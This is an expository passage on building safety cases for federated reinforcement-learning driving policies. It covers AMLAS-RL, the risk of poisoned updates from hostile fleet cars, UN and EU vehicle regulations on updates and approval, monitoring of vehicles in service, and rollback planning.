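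In the developers' trials, about 32% of missions neither reached the goal nor ended in a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Successful missions ended with an average of 161 units left, so they took only about 89 timesteps. A vehicle that fails to arrive in 250 timesteps has probably got stuck or is driving in circles, so more energy might not help.

The formulas for the model checker swap two outcome codes. The researchers define code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but their formulas require code 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and code 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. Taken literally, the formulas require the vehicle to crash in most missions and rarely reach the goal. The written requirements and the results show what the researchers meant, but a safety case still needs evidence that someone compared the formulas with the requirements.

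This example shows how AMLAS-RL works more than how safe a vehicle should be. The task runs entirely in simulation, and no road authority would accept a collision in 10% of trips. The researchers plan to repeat the task with a physical robot.

### What federated training would add

AMLAS-RL does not mention federated training, and no published version of it seems to. The additions here are proposals based on weaknesses that separate studies have found in federated systems.

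During scoping, the manufacturer has to define what the claim covers. If each car normalises its inputs with its own averages, the claim has to cover those averages as well as the shared weights. The manufacturer also has to name the protections outside the learned policy. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a backup component that does not rely on learning can reduce what the learned component has to achieve. A radar-based shield could be that backup if it has its own evidence and federated training cannot change it.

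The requirements should include limits for each environment, because a low overall collision rate can hide frequent collisions on ice. They should also limit how far one vehicle can change the policy. Suppose ten cars count equally in the average and the server caps each car's change to $\theta_2$, the braking weight, at 0.1 per round. One hostile car can then move the average by 0.01 per round, which changes the braking by 0.05 m/s² at a closing speed of 5 m/s. If the other cars do not correct this, the change in braking can accumulate to 5 m/s² over 100 rounds. The manufacturer therefore also needs to limit the total change between consecutive releases.

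Data management changes the most. AMLAS-RL requires training data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, but a server that never receives the trajectories cannot check any of this directly. Admission rules can replace some of the missing checks. For example, a car might need a valid certificate, a recent sensor and brake check and the current software before it can take part. Reserving places for cars in rare conditions can help with balance. If 2% of cars are on ice and the server draws ten at random, about 82% of rounds include no car on ice.

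The manufacturer would also need a log of every round, containing:

- digital fingerprints of the policy before and after the round;
- pseudonyms for the participating cars, with their software versions and latest sensor checks;
- the type of road and weather in which each car trained;
- the aggregation rule, its settings and the number of updates it rejected.

Such a log would show which cars took part but not what they learned. It would also reduce privacy, because a pseudonym logged on icy mountain roads every winter morning narrows down where its owner lives. A separate body could keep the list that links pseudonyms to cars and open it only after an incident.

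Developers need to justify the aggregation settings used in the learning stage. SecApp, the filter from the motorway study, withstood every attack only with well-chosen settings, so a safety case that names SecApp without giving its settings establishes very little. The developers should fix the settings before training and record any later change as a design change. If they rely on a convergence theorem, they also have to state its assumptions and explain why these hold for the fleet. The assumptions, which include that all honest cars drive in the same environment, will not hold for most fleets.

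A separate verification team would test the policy in every type of environment with scenarios that neither the server's operator nor the participants have seen. It could also rehearse attacks by adding simulated hostile cars to a copy of the training system. The team has to run all final tests after the last aggregation. Each release should package the weights, normalisation values and shield settings under a single version number. Otherwise a car could combine new weights with old normalisation values, which nobody has tested together.

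### Explanations as evidence

An explanation can support a safety claim only if a different result could have counted against that claim. A saliency map that highlights the car ahead adds little to a safety case if the assessor would also have found a reason to accept a map that highlighted the road. Developers should write down beforehand what a sound policy ought to rely on and which result would make them stop the release.

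The argument also needs a claim that the explanation is faithful, supported by its own evidence. If that evidence comes from changing the scene in a simulator, it directly supports the claim about the policy, and the explanation was mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

Explanations are more useful for detecting possible faults in a new version than for showing that it is safe. Suppose that 10% of new versions have a serious fault, and that a check of explanations flags 30% of faulty versions and 5% of sound ones. A flagged version has a 40% chance of being faulty, which easily justifies more tests. But a version that passes has a 7.6% chance, only slightly below the original 10%.

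In AMLAS-RL, explanations would help most when developers have to return to an earlier stage because of a result. For the delivery vehicle, developers could compare the inputs that matter in successful missions with those that matter when the vehicle runs out of energy. If the vehicle mostly gets stuck between an unsafe zone and the goal, they could change the reward or add such situations to the training plan. After a release, the same methods could show that the new version relies less on the gap than the old one, so testers know where to look first. Explanations cannot give a collision rate or rule out a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the explained states. Explanations of the final policy also do not show which vehicles shaped it.

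### What standards and vehicle rules ask for

Three voluntary standards cover different parts of the safety argument. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address and leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when every component works as designed, such as an averaged policy that brakes too late on ice. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles, including the AI's data and the argument for its safety.

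The law is moving in the same direction. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved its first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, continuous monitoring and a device that records safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also use a safety case to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Minutes quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) confirm that the rules depend more on the safety case, management system and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

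There are two texts because countries check vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with *type approval*, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before it goes on sale. A parallel global technical regulation, GTR No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected, which was about a month after the vote. The regulation does not cover driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, as Inside Global Tech notes. A policy like the one in the motorway study, which controls only acceleration, would therefore probably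 not need this kind of safety case if a human driver remained in charge.

Two older UN regulations, No. 155 on cybersecurity and No. 156 on software updates, matter for any policy that learns from a fleet. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that both rely on audits of the manufacturer's management systems, including interviews with the people responsible. Under No. 155, the manufacturer must also show that it manages risks from its suppliers. In federated training, every participating car in effect supplies part of the software, so the risk assessment ought to include poisoned updates, although the regulation was not written with such training in mind.

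The EU requires compliance with UN Regulation No. 156 for type approval. Since 7 July 2026, this requirement has applied to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer uses updates to change the vehicle's approved characteristics after registration. The EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

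The EU AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to a driving policy, because vehicles fall under a special category of products. The European Commission must instead take these requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. They include data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness, all of which are harder to demonstrate with federated training.

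China has published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types with automated driving from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

None of these texts is specifically about federated reinforcement learning. A UN group on AI is drafting a reference document that, according to an agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs, will cover traceability, data, monitoring and assurance arguments.

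### When a new policy needs fresh approval

Each round of federated training produces new weights. UN Regulation No. 156 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021) defines software as digital data and instructions, so the weights count as software, and sending them to the cars is a software update. Under the regulation, the manufacturer must assess every update before release to determine whether it affects an approved system, adds or changes a function, or means earlier test results no longer apply to the vehicle. Records of each update must include its purpose, the vehicles it is for and whether the manufacturer sought approval.

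These questions suggest the following treatment of a driving policy that forms part of an approved system:

| Change | Probable consequence |
|---|---|
| The server completes a round, but no car drives with the result | No approval; the server logs the round |
| Cars receive new weights, and repeated tests confirm the approved performance | A recorded assessment, and possibly an extension of the approval |
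| Cars receive new weights, and the old test results no longer apply | New tests and an extended or new approval |
| The policy gains a function, such as changing lanes, or a new environment, such as snow | An extended or new approval |

The second row is the difficult one. Minutes quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) record a strict view among UN experts that each new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs its own approval. Draft guidance from 2023, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is less strict and would require renewed certification only if an update significantly changes a certified function. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group on automated driving still lists system updates among the topics for its future work.

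For a neural network, "significantly" is hard to define. A manufacturer could compare how the old and new policies brake in a million recorded states. The largest difference in each type of dangerous situation is a better measure than the average because, as with surrogate trees, policies that agree closely overall can still differ greatly in emergencies. For a policy with only a few inputs, a verifier could calculate an upper limit on the difference over all permitted states. Without such a limit, it is safest to assume that an earlier test result does not apply to the new version until someone repeats the test.

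Approval also conflicts with how reinforcement learning works. In an ordinary federated round, every car drives with the latest policy and keeps changing its own copy. A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules this out because it describes retraining as producing a new version that must be verified, validated and assessed again before a controlled update. Each car would therefore need two copies of the policy, an approved one that drives and another that trains in the background. The safety case would also have to cover the approved copy's random variation in braking, which lets the car try new actions.

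If the approved copy stays the same for months, the training copy learns from driving that it would no longer do. A policy gradient can correct for this by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. But the correction reduces the amount of useful data by a factor of about

$$e^{\,n\Delta^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions in a trajectory, $\Delta$ is the difference between the average braking of the two copies, and $\sigma$ is the random spread around the average. For 20 decisions and a spread of 1 m/s², a difference of 0.2 m/s² makes 1,000 recorded trajectories worth about 450 new ones. With a difference of 0.5 m/s², they are worth about seven.

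Frequent releases would keep the data fresh but require frequent approvals. The manufacturer could instead do most of the training in simulation and use road data to correct the simulator. Methods such as DDPG can learn from older driving data without this correction, but their estimates are still unreliable for actions that the approved policy rarely takes. The published driving studies avoid the problem because their cars did not need approval to drive.

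### Watching the policy in service

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor automated vehicles after release, because a safety case depends on assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. The manufacturer can choose a measurement and set a limit for each important assumption. For example, if the case assumes that the shield intervenes once per 1,000 miles, a higher rate casts doubt on the case even if no vehicle has crashed.

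A manufacturer can detect a problem much sooner by counting frequent events, such as interventions, than by counting crashes. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of interventions from one to two per 1,000 miles. Over 20,000 miles, the manufacturer would expect 20 interventions at the old rate and 40 at the new one. An alarm set at 30 would detect the doubling about 95% of the time, and would go off about 2% of the time if the rate had not changed. A hundred cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover this distance in one day. If the old version crashed as often as human drivers, about 1.9 times per million miles, detecting a doubling of crashes with equal certainty would take about 10.5 million miles, or almost a year and a half with the same cars.

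This is a good reason to release a new policy to a small group first. The group has to include cars in every environment the release is for, since testing a hundred cars in a dry city would not show how the policy handles ice. The manufacturer also has to check that interventions are a fair indicator of danger. A policy that causes the shield to overestimate gaps would trigger fewer interventions while being more dangerous.

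When monitoring reveals a failure, developers should follow the same loop as AMLAS-RL. If the vehicle broke a requirement, they revise the training and test plans. If it met every requirement and still caused harm, the requirements were wrong, and they return to the first or second stage. In either case, they test every later version on the situation where the failure occurred. In a federated fleet, the records of the failure are stored in one car, so the manufacturer needs permission to collect them. The data recorder that the UN rules require will help investigate crashes, but it may not store everything that influenced the policy's decision or anything about its training.

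### Going back to an earlier version

*Rollback* means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one. The update rules reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* require a car to be able to restore its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. They do not cover a policy that installs correctly but brakes too late, so the manufacturer has to plan for this case itself and keep the last approved package ready, including its normalisation values and shield settings.

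The earlier version may no longer be safe to use. If version 42 fixed a fault on wet roads but introduced another on ice, returning to version 41 brings back the wet-road fault. The manufacturer could keep version 42 in warm regions and use version 41 only where ice is likely, but then it needs a valid safety case for both. Where neither version is safe, the car has to stop driving itself.

Restoring the cars also leaves the training system unchanged, so the next round starts from the faulty policy unless the server returns to an earlier one too. The log of rounds shows how far back to go. If a hostile car joined in round 300, and versions 41 and 42 came from rounds 350 and 400, returning to version 41 would keep 50 rounds of possibly harmful influence. The last version free of that influence came from before round 300.

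The reliable remedy is to restart training from the last policy before round 300, without the hostile car. Deleting the hostile car's updates would not be enough, even if the server had kept them, because they changed the policy that all the other cars used in later rounds, which in turn changed the driving data those cars learned from. The retrained policy needs its own tests and safety case.
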